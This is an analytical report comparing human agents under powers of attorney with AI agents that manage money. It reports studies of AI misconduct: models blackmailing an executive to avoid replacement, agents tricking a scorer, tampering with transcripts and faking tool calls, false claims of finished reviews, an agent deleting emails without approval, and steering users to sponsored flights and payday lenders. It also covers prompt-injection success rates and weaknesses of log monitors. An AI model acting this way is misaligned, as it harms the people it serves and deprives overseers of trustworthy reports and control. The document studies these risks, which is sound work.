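Companies also add checks that are separate from the model. In Anthropic's products, one check inspects web pages and other incoming material for planted instructions, and auto mode checks the agent's actions. To test both together, Anthropic's staff set up 129 web-browsing environments containing high-quality attacks and made ten attempts in each. Without the checks, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 environments and against Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, in 71. With the checks on, no attack succeeded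 against either model.

None of the 1,290 attempts succeeded, which is impressive but, as with the audits of randomly chosen payees, doesn't establish a rate of zero. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.23% at the 95% confidence level. However, ten attempts in the same environment are not really independent. Counting only the 129 environments, up to 2.3% of similar ones might still be vulnerable. In addition, the product's developer ran the test itself.

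Anthropic says the improvement comes from making an attack get past two checks that fail independently. That is plausible, because one examines incoming text and the other examines actions. But a test in which no attack succeeds can't show whether a single unusual attack would defeat both. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* compares the result with OpenAI's admission the previous December that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

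Asking the user for approval can also prevent unwanted payments. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, but in only 7.4% when OpenAI gave it a policy on when to stop and ask the user. For Astra, the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. OpenAI tested prompt injection separately, so these figures do not measure how well the policy would stop an outsider's attack.

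### What a low rate means over many exposures

An agent that reads email every day will encounter more than one hostile message. Let *s* be the chance that one such message succeeds and *n* the number the agent reads. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

We can test this formula against some of the published results, because they give one rate for a single attempt and another for many. Anthropic's card gives these figures for its two newest Opus models and for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives them for Opus 4.5, using an older and very strong set of attacks.

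| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula always gives too high a figure, especially when there are many attempts, because attempts in the same situation tend to succeed or fail together. For example, in Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen, attackers made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario. The average success rate was therefore about 0.5%, but the rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13.

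The formula may be more accurate for a household, because the hostile messages come from different people trying different things. The next table uses rates from the tests and assumes that one hostile message a week reaches the agent. That frequency is only illustrative, and ordinary criminals would probably succeed less often than prize-winning specialists.

| Chance per hostile message | After 12 messages | After a year (52) | After five years (260) |
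|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 31% | 81% | More than 99% |
| 0.5% | 6% | 23% | 73% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 41% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% |

A success rate of 0.2% per manipulation attempt would be an excellent test result, but it gives an agent about a 10% chance of succumbing within a year. Keeping the risk to 3% over five years requires a rate 20 times lower. An attentive user can correct the first failure and change the agent's settings, but an unsupervised agent keeps reading messages with the same weakness.

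Attackers can also reuse attacks that work. Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks against the models they had originally defeated, and for the Claude and GPT models at least half worked again. Suppose a thief makes 500 attempts to find an attack that succeeds, then sends it to 10,000 people who use the same AI agent. At an average success rate of 0.2%, he would expect 20 victims, but if his proven attack works half the time, he would expect 5,000. The real number would probably be well below 5,000, because the researchers repeated the attacks in identical scenarios, whereas households have different accounts and ask for different things.

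Switching to another company's model provides limited protection. The 44 attacks that defeated Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the others. Attacks on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A thief who finds an attack that works on the most resistant agent can therefore use it against many others, and the same text may also work on a second model used to check the first.

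### When the target is a person

In cases about powers of attorney, the person under pressure is often the principal. Undue influence, which is pressure or manipulation that replaces a person's own judgment with someone else's, frequently happens when the principal signs the document. One issue in the validity disputes that Keilitz and colleagues found was whether somebody had coerced or unduly influenced the principal at the signing.

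Similarly, a nephew could talk his aunt into connecting an AI agent to her bank account and choose the settings himself. She would then be exposed to abuse by him, as with a power of attorney, and to attacks on the agent by strangers for as long as it operates.

An attack on the principal often leaves signs that other people can see. People's Law School, which publishes legal guidance for the public in British Columbia, advises human agents to notice whether the principal seems afraid of a carer, makes gifts to a "new best friend" or cannot explain a large withdrawal. If somebody deceives the principal's AI agent instead, she doesn't know that anything has happened and behaves as before, so her relatives can notice only the change in her bank balance.

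Human agents are also targets, and People's Law School warns them that criminals look for unsuspecting people with access to money. For example, a son who manages his mother's account may get a call from someone who claims to be a relative in trouble and to need a transfer immediately. He has a legal duty to protect her from such scams. If he neglects his duties, a court can make him replace the lost money with his own, although he is not automatically liable for every fraud.

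This gives the son a reason to ring the relative back before he pays. An AI agent has no money of its own to lose, so its caution has to come from its training and from the checks around it. After a scam, the son should also gather the records, alert the bank and the police, and consider suing on his mother's behalf. An agent that still treats a fraudulent invoice as real will do none of this, so somebody else must discover the loss first.

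### AI agents and frail principals as targets

An AI agent may nevertheless be harder to scam than the person it serves. Romance scams exploit loneliness and prize scams exploit hope, but an agent that pays bills doesn't need to have either. Much of the advice from People's Law School is also easy to automate. The agent can compare prices after every sales pitch, refuse to pay a fee for a prize and check that the plumber's bank details match last month's. A tired or confused person may sometimes forget to do these things.

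This argument is strongest for scams that people already know how to recognise and weaker for attacks aimed at software. For example, a person reading a web page would probably ignore a sentence addressed to AI agents, or never see it. Agents can also give in to ordinary pressure, as when the stranger obtained 124 email records by saying the request was urgent.

The competitions do not show whether AI agents are safer than frail people, because frail people were not tested on the same attacks. Anthropic's automated check did far better than its human testers at stopping dangerous computer commands, but the commands were not scams. A fair comparison would give an AI agent and older volunteers the same fraudulent letters and emails, along with genuine ones, because an agent that refused every bill would avoid the fraudulent ones but be useless.

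The agent's effect on the danger also depends on whether it replaces the principal's own access to the money. Suppose she has a 10% chance of losing money to a scam in a given year, and the agent has a 2% chance. If the agent takes over all payments, the risk falls to 2%. If she keeps her debit card and keeps answering the telephone, a thief can target either of them, and the combined risk is nearly 12%. In that case, the agent helps only if it also prevents some of the scams aimed at her, for example by filtering her email.

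### From test results to money lost

Laboratory attackers have advantages that a real thief usually lacks. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attackers could read the agent's conversation with its user and knew which action they had to cause. The researchers therefore treat the attackers' success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. They did not test longer exchanges, in which an attacker can adapt to the agent's replies. *Agents of Chaos* suggests that longer exchanges can be effective, because its agents gave up some of their information only after several messages.

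An agent's resistance to manipulation also depends on the setting. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in one coding environment. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A good result for a coding agent is therefore little evidence of how the same model would perform when paying bills on a website. A VentureBeat comparison from mid-2026 found that Anthropic reported results for four settings, OpenAI for one and Google for none.

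None of these percentages is the chance that a household will lose money. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about OpenAI's rates, which count successful attempts in a test environment. To estimate a household's expected loss over a year, one would have to multiply four numbers:

*n* × *s* × average theft × share never recovered

If the agent reads 52 hostile messages a year, each has a 0.2% chance of success (*s*), the average theft is $1,000 and the bank recovers half the money, the expected loss is $52 a year. If the agent reads only one hostile message a year, the expected loss is $1. The experiments provide an estimate of *s*, which is probably too high for ordinary thieves. The other three numbers would have to come from banks and deployers, which could count the hostile messages their customers' agents read and the payments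 they could not recover.

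## Experiments on whether AI agents act only for their principals

An AI agent with no greed of its own may still serve somebody other than its principal. A thief has to trick the agent into working for him, but the company that deploys it can simply give it instructions. The agent may also pursue a goal it acquired in training, or harm the principal by being too eager to please her.

### Private gain

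In the English court files, theft usually made a relative richer. An AI agent has no personal need for money, so it lacks the motive behind most thefts under powers of attorney.

When an AI agent sends money to the wrong place, some person or company receives it. Anyone looking into a suspicious payment should ask who received it and whether the recipient influenced the agent. The recipient may be innocent, since a company can collect $300 a month for a forgotten alarm without having done anything to the agent.

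### Goals that come from training

Developers train a model partly by rewarding some outputs over others, and instead of the intended task it may learn to do something that usually goes with the reward, such as passing a test. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that a model cannot strategically pursue a harmful goal unless its preferences influence its behaviour. A chatbot's statement to a user that it would rather not be replaced is weak evidence until somebody sees what it does when a replacement is on the way.

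Anthropic tested this in 2025 with 16 models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, a model managed a fictional company's email. It read messages showing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

Critics objected that the scenario was contrived, and Anthropic accepted much of this criticism. It had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and it knew of no such blackmail in real use. A model might also treat an obviously staged situation as fiction and act out the expected plot, but one result counts against that explanation. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it said the situation was a test.

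Developers have long since replaced these models, so the percentages are out of date. They show that a model can act against the people it works for even when no money is at stake, but they don't measure how often an agent that pays bills would resist a daughter who wanted to switch to another company's product.

Some newer evidence comes from tests that went wrong. According to an August 2026 report by the British government's AI Security Institute, cited by Genasci Smith and colleagues, agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases, and some tried to deceive real people.

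The attack on Hugging Face in July is more informative about motive, because outside investigators examined the agents' reasoning and messages. Two of the three investigators were from METR and the third was from Redwood Research, another research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's premises. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

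The agents were supposed to solve a set of hacking challenges, some of which seemed impossible. Much of their discussion was about how to pass these by tricking the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack arose from this work and "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", rather than by the prospect of stealing the answers.

OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack, so a pass obtained by fooling the scorer was useless to it. The agents gained no money or property, but they still pursued the score against their principal's interests.

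A household agent could do something similar on a small scale. If its developer had rewarded it for clearing invoices, it might pay a disputed bill because that is the quickest way to clear it. This example is hypothetical. The Hugging Face agents ran without many of the usual safeguards, and the investigators had to infer the motive afterwards.

Disobedience alone does not show that an agent is pursuing a goal of its own. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that in February 2026, an AI security researcher at Meta told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails without waiting. The agent may have lost track of the instruction, as a careless assistant might.

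### Pleasing the principal

Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which encourages answers that people like. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable.

For a user in good health, an agreeable agent is mostly an irritation. If it supports a foolish purchase, she will see the result and may trust it less next time. The danger is greater for a woman with dementia who wants to send $5,000 to someone she met last month. An agent that aims to please her will send the money, whereas a son might call the bank even if it made her angry with him.

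Ignoring her wishes would not be loyal either. Whitton (2013), in *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest*, explains that the uniform statute prefers "substituted judgment", which means deciding as the principal would have decided. A loyal agent would therefore ask what this woman would have wanted when she was well. An agent that has learned to seek approval has learned the wrong goal, because her approval today is a poor guide to what she would have wanted then.

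### Flights that pay a commission

An AI agent's deployer has the clearest motive to make it disloyal to the user, because the deployer can earn money from what the user buys. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models on this conflict. Each model acted as a travel-booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The model's standing instructions encouraged but did not require it to favour those airlines.

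The user asked for a flight, and the model could recommend one of two. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the experiment, reports that the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other cost $500 to $700 on a comparable schedule.

Wu and colleagues found that 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen 3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). Even when the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, models recommended the more expensive one in 21% of cases.

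At the middle of each price range, the sponsored flight costs $750 more. If a principal lets the agent book whatever it recommends, an agent that picks the sponsored flight half the time would add roughly $375 to the average booking.

In a second test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor, and many models brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers detected no false statements about either flight. But when the models mentioned the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time and left out the price about 21% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, which steered users relatively rarely in the first test, failed to disclose the sponsorship in about 98% of such cases.

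*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the models were only following instructions, which it argues is good for safety. It also argues that the test does not show ChatGPT or Grok steering real customers. It adds that the lowest fare is not always the best flight and that a richer traveller may reasonably pay more for a better airline.

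The objection is right about real customers but less convincing as a defence of the agent. A son who booked his mother on a more expensive flight because an airline asked him to would be disloyal to her. Obedience also does not explain the whole result, since the same wording produced a rate of 83% from one model and 28% from another. Differences in airline quality do not explain it either, because the researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial.

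The defence is even harder to make in a third test. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the model had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, only when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". A model could have obeyed by never mentioning them. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned them in at most 1% of cases, but every other model that Wu and colleagues tested promoted them more than 60% of the time.

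Maier and colleagues got similar results with twelve models, ten of them not in the original study. The ten new models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials. The two from the original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, did so in 53.0%, and they promoted a payday lender in all 200 of their trials. Such figures can be sensitive to grading errors. In the replication's first attempt, the rate for sponsored flights was 4.7% because the grading model ran out of space before giving a verdict.

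The same researchers found that if the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0% for the ten models and to zero for the other two. At 1.0%, steering would add only $7.50 to the average booking. A woman who cannot supervise her agent will not type this request, although an attentive traveller easily could. Her daughter might save it in the agent's settings, but the experiment tested only requests typed in the conversation.

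### When the customer still chooses

Many people let an AI system suggest products but make the final choice themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well this protects them from promotion. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books were sponsored, so a reader who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

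| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

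Moving the sponsored books to the front of the list made little difference. Persuasion had a large effect, which labels did not reduce by a statistically significant amount. This is worrying for the inattentive and inexpert principals, whose protection is that they can still look at what the agent proposes.

Participants who used a chatbot rated the experience more highly than those who used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them. A deployer that measures an agent's loyalty by customer satisfaction could therefore miss steering completely, just as Social Security learned little about misuse from beneficiaries' satisfaction.

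The harm in this experiment was small, because the books were free and the sponsored ones were no worse on average than the rest. Participants could exchange their book for $1. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who preferred to keep theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Someone persuaded to choose a particular pension or care home might regret it more.

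The flight experiments are the closer comparison for an incapacitated principal, because in them the model itself favours one of the options. An agent that buys without asking does not need to persuade anyone.

A company can also influence the choice earlier, by deciding which questions the agent asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this in a simulation. Suppose a sponsored laptop has an excellent battery but is heavy. The assistant asks the user how much battery life she needs but never asks about weight. She answers truthfully, and a second program that knows nothing about the sponsorship recommends the laptop that best fits her answers. Each step looks honest, but she ends up with a laptop too heavy for her. The simulation does not measure how often real shoppers lose out this way, and in some of its cases the sponsored product is the best one.

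### An incentive to steer and proof of steering

These experiments show what models do when a company gives them a reason to favour a sponsor. They don't show whether companies give models such reasons in the products they sell. Genasci Smith and colleagues discuss Amazon's "Buy for Me", an agent introduced in April 2025 that buys products from other companies' websites for people using Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of a broader assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which draws on a user's shopping history and preferences.

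The service can help shoppers by finding products that Amazon does not sell. Amazon also benefits, because customers stay in its app and Amazon can collect data on what they buy from its competitors. It could direct customers towards companies that advertise with it. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs their interests against the company's own products, profits and advertising relationships.

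The arrangement gives Amazon an incentive to steer purchases, and users could not easily detect it. The example contains no evidence that the agent has ever chosen a worse product for Amazon's benefit. To show that, a researcher would need to compare what the agent buys with and without the commercial relationship, keeping products and prices the same. An outsider can rarely remove the relationship, and a single expensive purchase proves little because the product may have been better.

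The flight experiments made a controlled comparison, but in a setting the researchers built. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, argues that researchers should study the websites consumers use, because consumers do not normally access these models through developers' programming interfaces. It says it is unclear whether popular assistants are neutral. It also notes that OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026, so the incentive to steer users is growing. However, an advertisement shown separately from the answer is not itself steering, nor is it evidence that the answer has changed.

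Companies also have a reason not to steer customers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a booking service depends on repeat customers and would lose them if it made too many bad recommendations. But this deters a company only if customers notice the bad recommendations and leave. A woman with dementia does neither, so a deployer could treat her worse than its other customers without losing her business.

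### Honest relatives with something to gain

An agent can be loyal to the principal and still benefit from the principal's money. Whitton describes an imaginary client, Douglas, who appoints his wife as his agent and wants her to be able to make gifts to herself and their children. The couple have already helped one son buy a home, put their daughter through law school and paid the other son's legal bills. If Douglas loses capacity and his wife continues in this way, she and the children will benefit from his money as he intended.

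His elder son is next in line to act as agent. Whitton supposes that he and Douglas own a rental property together. If the son sells it for more than its market value to pay his father's medical costs, he gets his share of the price but has done nothing wrong under the uniform statute. If he sells it cheaply because he is in debt and needs cash quickly, he has breached his duty. He benefits from both sales, so benefiting from a sale does not in itself make it disloyal.

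The common law is stricter and can hold an agent liable for benefiting without the principal's consent, even if the principal loses nothing. Whitton gives two reasons for relaxing this rule for powers of attorney: relatives very often have conflicts of interest, and a principal who has lost capacity can no longer consent.

Even the relaxed rule leaves some honest relatives open to liability. A daughter who continues her mother's yearly gifts to the family, including gifts to herself, is doing what her mother expects. But she cannot argue that the gifts are in her mother's best interest, because her mother gets nothing in return. Whitton advises principals to write such wishes into the power of attorney or adjust the duty of loyalty to allow for them.

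An AI agent with no interests could still fail Douglas badly. If it aimed only to protect his savings, it would stop the gifts. To do better, it would have to know what he wanted, and principals often make their wishes known informally. His wife knows his wishes from years of making decisions with him, but their son doesn't, because the couple kept the amounts secret from the children. An AI agent with access to the bank records would know more about past gifts than the son does, but it might not know that the couple adjusted what each child would inherit to make up for the differences. It might then make similar gifts without adjusting the inheritances.

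The likely failures also depend on whether the agent or its deployer gains or loses when the principal overpays. Suppose an agent books the $1,350 flight when a $600 one would do. If the agent is a son who will inherit half his mother's estate, he loses $375 of his future inheritance, which gives him a reason to choose the cheaper flight. If the agent is an AI whose deployer earns a 10% commission, the deployer receives $135 instead of $60, so it gains $75 from a decision that costs the principal $750.

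The positions are reversed when the decision is whether to pay for better care. The son keeps half of every dollar his mother does not spend, while the deployer earns nothing unless she spends it. Heirs therefore have a reason to spend too little on the principal, and deployers on commission have a reason to spend too much. In one English case, the sole heir let his mother's care-home fees fall £29,000 behind. Overspending is harder to detect because the businesses that receive the extra money, such as hotels, do not complain about it.

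### Which company a penalty should reach

An AI agent does not enrich itself, but the experiments do not show that it will be loyal. Penalties for steering therefore have to fall on a company that can change how the agent behaves.

The deployer is the obvious party to hold accountable, because it writes the standing instructions and collects the commission. Wu and colleagues argue for holding the websites that run chatbots accountable, not only the developers of the models. They found that most models recommended the sponsored flight less often when instructed to put the customer first, so a deployer bears some responsibility if it leaves that instruction out.

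GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini were exceptions, often recommending the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when instructed to act only in the customer's interest. A deployer using either model could give it that instruction and still get an agent that favored the sponsored flight. The deployer could have discovered the problem by testing the model before offering it to customers, but only the developer could retrain it.

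## What complete logs reveal and who reads them

Penalising a deployer for steering requires evidence of what the agent bought and which instructions it had. The software around the model can provide good evidence of both by recording each step as it happens.

### What a log contains

Suppose an AI agent pays a plumber's invoice for a woman with dementia. A full log of the task would include:

- the deployer's standing instructions and the request that started the task;
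- the text of every email, invoice and web page that the agent opened;
- each tool call, such as an instruction to the bank to send $400, and the bank's response;
- any reasoning that the model wrote before acting;
- the final message to the user.

A son with a power of attorney might account for the same payment months later, from memory and whatever receipts he kept. He also decides what to include, so he can write "plumber, $400" without mentioning that the plumber is his friend or that someone else offered to do the job for $250.

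The log can help explain why an agent misspent money, because it preserves the text the model was working from. If the agent paid a thief, the log contains the sentence in the invoice that changed the account number. If it booked an overpriced flight, the log contains the deployer's instruction to favour that airline. A bias from training leaves no such text, so finding it requires testing the model.

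*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) separates what an agent writes about its work from the record of its actions. The model writes the plan and the final report, while the surrounding software records the tool calls. The record of tool calls is therefore like a bank statement, and the final report is like the son's accounting.

Even a record of tool calls can mislead. In the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, some agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried to tamper with them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Anyone checking whether a payment went out should also look at the bank's records, because the agent did not produce them.

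### How complete the record is

Not every product gives its users a log like this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agent products up to the end of 2025. Ten provided detailed records of actions along with the model's visible reasoning. Six showed a summary of the reasoning without detailed tool calls. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only told users when they had reached a usage limit. For many business products, the researchers could not tell whether customers could monitor individual tasks.

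These figures describe what companies documented, since the researchers did not test how the agents behaved. A company may also keep records that it does not show to users. Only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments when the researchers asked them to correct the entries.

Different companies may hold different parts of the record. A bill-paying service could rent its model from one company and its agent software from another. A daughter who asked the service for her mother's log might then receive a list of payments without the instructions or web pages that led to them. Records can also be scattered within one product, because some agents delegate parts of a task to other AI agents, called subagents. Smyth and colleagues had to collect the subagents' records separately to find out which files an agent had covered.

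The bank and the payee hold the records of what happens after the agent sends a payment. The bank may not know that software was involved. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 products published stable identifiers that a website could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could confirm where they came from.

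*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a digital credential that identifies the agent, the user who authorised it and the actions it may take. A bank that kept these credentials could later establish that an AI agent had made a payment and whether the user had permitted it, but not whether the payment was worth making.

The log also has to exist when somebody needs it. Anthropic found the earliest of its three incidents at least 12 weeks after it happened, so deleting records after 60 days would have destroyed the evidence. An executor reviewing a dead woman's finances might need records that are several years old.

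A log that has been preserved is still useless to people who cannot open it. An incapacitated principal may own the account but be unable to use it. If her nephew set up the agent and chose the password, he is the only relative who can read the log, and his conduct is what most needs checking.

### What agents report about their own work

Users often rely on the agent's final message instead of the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with 17 software developers who described making spot checks rather than full reviews. The two researchers then compared final messages with logs in 5,851 real coding sessions. A message mentioned about one action in eleven, and a language model given only the message could reconstruct about a fifth of the log.

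An agent isn't dishonest just because it leaves things out, since few people want to hear about every file it opened. But the messages covered just as much in sessions that later needed human correction as in those that didn't, so a brief message gave no warning of trouble. The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what it had done.

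Smyth and colleagues looked for statements that the log contradicted. They asked agents running on 12 models to review collections of documents or code and report how they had carried out the review. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread, even though a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. Together, these two outcomes made up from 59% of incomplete runs for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, a sister model of Sol.

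Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more (76.8%), but their users knew that the files still needed checking.

The percentages do not apply directly to household bills. Smyth and colleagues chose large, complicated collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. Paying one invoice is much simpler than those tasks, but a family might well ask an agent to check a year of bank statements for unfamiliar charges, which is closer to the experiment.

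How often agents falsely claim success varies widely with the type of task. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined simulated tasks in which agents claimed success although the state of the system showed that they had failed. Agents made such claims in 3% of failures in one set of telecoms tasks but in 45–48% in other settings. The figure was 75.8% for a group of coding agents that assessed their own work.

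Users report the same problem outside the laboratory. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, 679 complaints (10.3%) were about agents that misreported their actions. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent. The agent gave inaccurate reports in 22.58% of these episodes.

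Both studies count only failures that a user noticed. Tang and colleagues' method would find no failures in the sessions of a woman with dementia who never objected.

Newer models may report more honestly. In coding tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke misleading reports, GPT-5.6 Sol produced them four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Smyth and colleagues tested Sol but not Astra. They suggest misleading reports may come from training that rewards a convincing final message as much as finished work, although they did not test this explanation.

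### What written reasoning adds

A model's written reasoning might explain why it acted, but logs often contain very little of it. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, only 11.5% of sessions included any separate reasoning text. The median length of that text was 40 characters, which suggests the products had saved summaries rather than the original reasoning.

Written reasoning can also leave out the real cause of a decision. To test this, researchers change one thing the model reads. If its answer changes, they check whether the reasoning mentions that influence. OpenAI ran such tests on health questions, varying a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's had.

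A plausible written reason for choosing a sponsored hotel is therefore weak evidence that the sponsorship had no effect. A better test is to run the same request again without the sponsor's instruction. A deployer can easily do this with software, but nobody can rerun a son's decision to see what he would have chosen if the plumber were not his friend.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that monitorability, or how well a reviewer can detect misbehaviour from the available record, has fallen since Sol. The system card attributes the decline mainly to shorter written reasoning that contains less of the evidence a reviewer needs. Reviewers who saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved overall, and it has extended automated monitoring to all of the model's tool use in its products.

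Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra's reasoning is not in words, which would make it harder to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist and several colleagues criticised The Information, which first reported the design, for causing undue alarm.

Losing an agent's written reasoning does limited damage to the detection of misspent household money, because a payment to the wrong company appears among the tool calls whatever the model wrote beforehand. The reasoning matters more for deciding whether the payment was a mistake or a sign of disloyalty. OpenAI accepts that actions alone sometimes cannot separate honest mistakes from strategic misbehaviour. The principal needs her money back in either case, but a court deciding whether to penalise the deployer may want to know which it was.

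### How well automated reviewers work

A deployer with thousands of users cannot have people read every log, so software must do most of the reviewing. Language models can be poor reviewers. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used one to judge whether the log supported the claims in an agent's report, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. Of these, the model caught 26 of 63 unsupported claims (41%) and wrongly rejected 7 of 36 supported ones (19%), so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

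A second round of checking can remove many false alarms. In Tang and colleagues' study, a model first flagged 29,896 possible episodes. A second pass kept 53.9% of them, and experts judged 93% of a sample of those kept to be genuine. The first pass often made the error of flagging conduct that the developer had not minded. A reviewer of household accounts could make the same error with Douglas's gifts to his children, which look suspicious to anyone who doesn't know what he wanted.

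Simpler methods sometimes do better. Advani found that classifiers based on word frequencies identified four to eight times as many false claims of success as the best language-model judge, for the same amount of human checking. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested rules that recalculate an agent's stated total from the figures it received and confirm that it made every required call. The rules caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 runs. On the same runs, a statistical monitor caught 54% with a false-alarm rate of 17%. With a further check on coverage, the rules caught 96%.

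Social Security could have recalculated the totals on its payees' annual forms, which is basic bookkeeping. But a badly written rule can be worse than guessing. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a rule that flagged any answer containing a number absent from the agent's sources. Only 24% of the flagged answers were wrong, a smaller share than among answers in general, partly because the rule counted list numbers and parts of dates as unsupported figures.

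False alarms are a bigger problem when misconduct is rare. Suppose a deployer reviews 10,000 logs and 20 of them contain misconduct. The next table applies the measured rates to these logs, although the studies tested quite different tasks.

| Reviewer | Real cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, at Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's rates | 8 | About 1,940 |
| Statistical monitor, at Dubey's rates | 11 | About 1,700 |
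| Rules, at Dubey's rates | 12 | None, or up to about 460 |

The last figure is a range because zero false alarms in 63 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 4.6% at the 95% confidence level. With either of the other reviewers, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Staff who investigated hundreds of alarms without finding anything would probably start to ignore them.

### How many logs to sample

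A deployer that only wants to know whether it has a problem can review a random sample. Let *r* be the share of logs that contain misconduct, *d* the share of those cases that the reviewer recognises, and *n* the number of logs in the sample. The chance of finding at least one case is:

1 − (1 − *rd*)ⁿ

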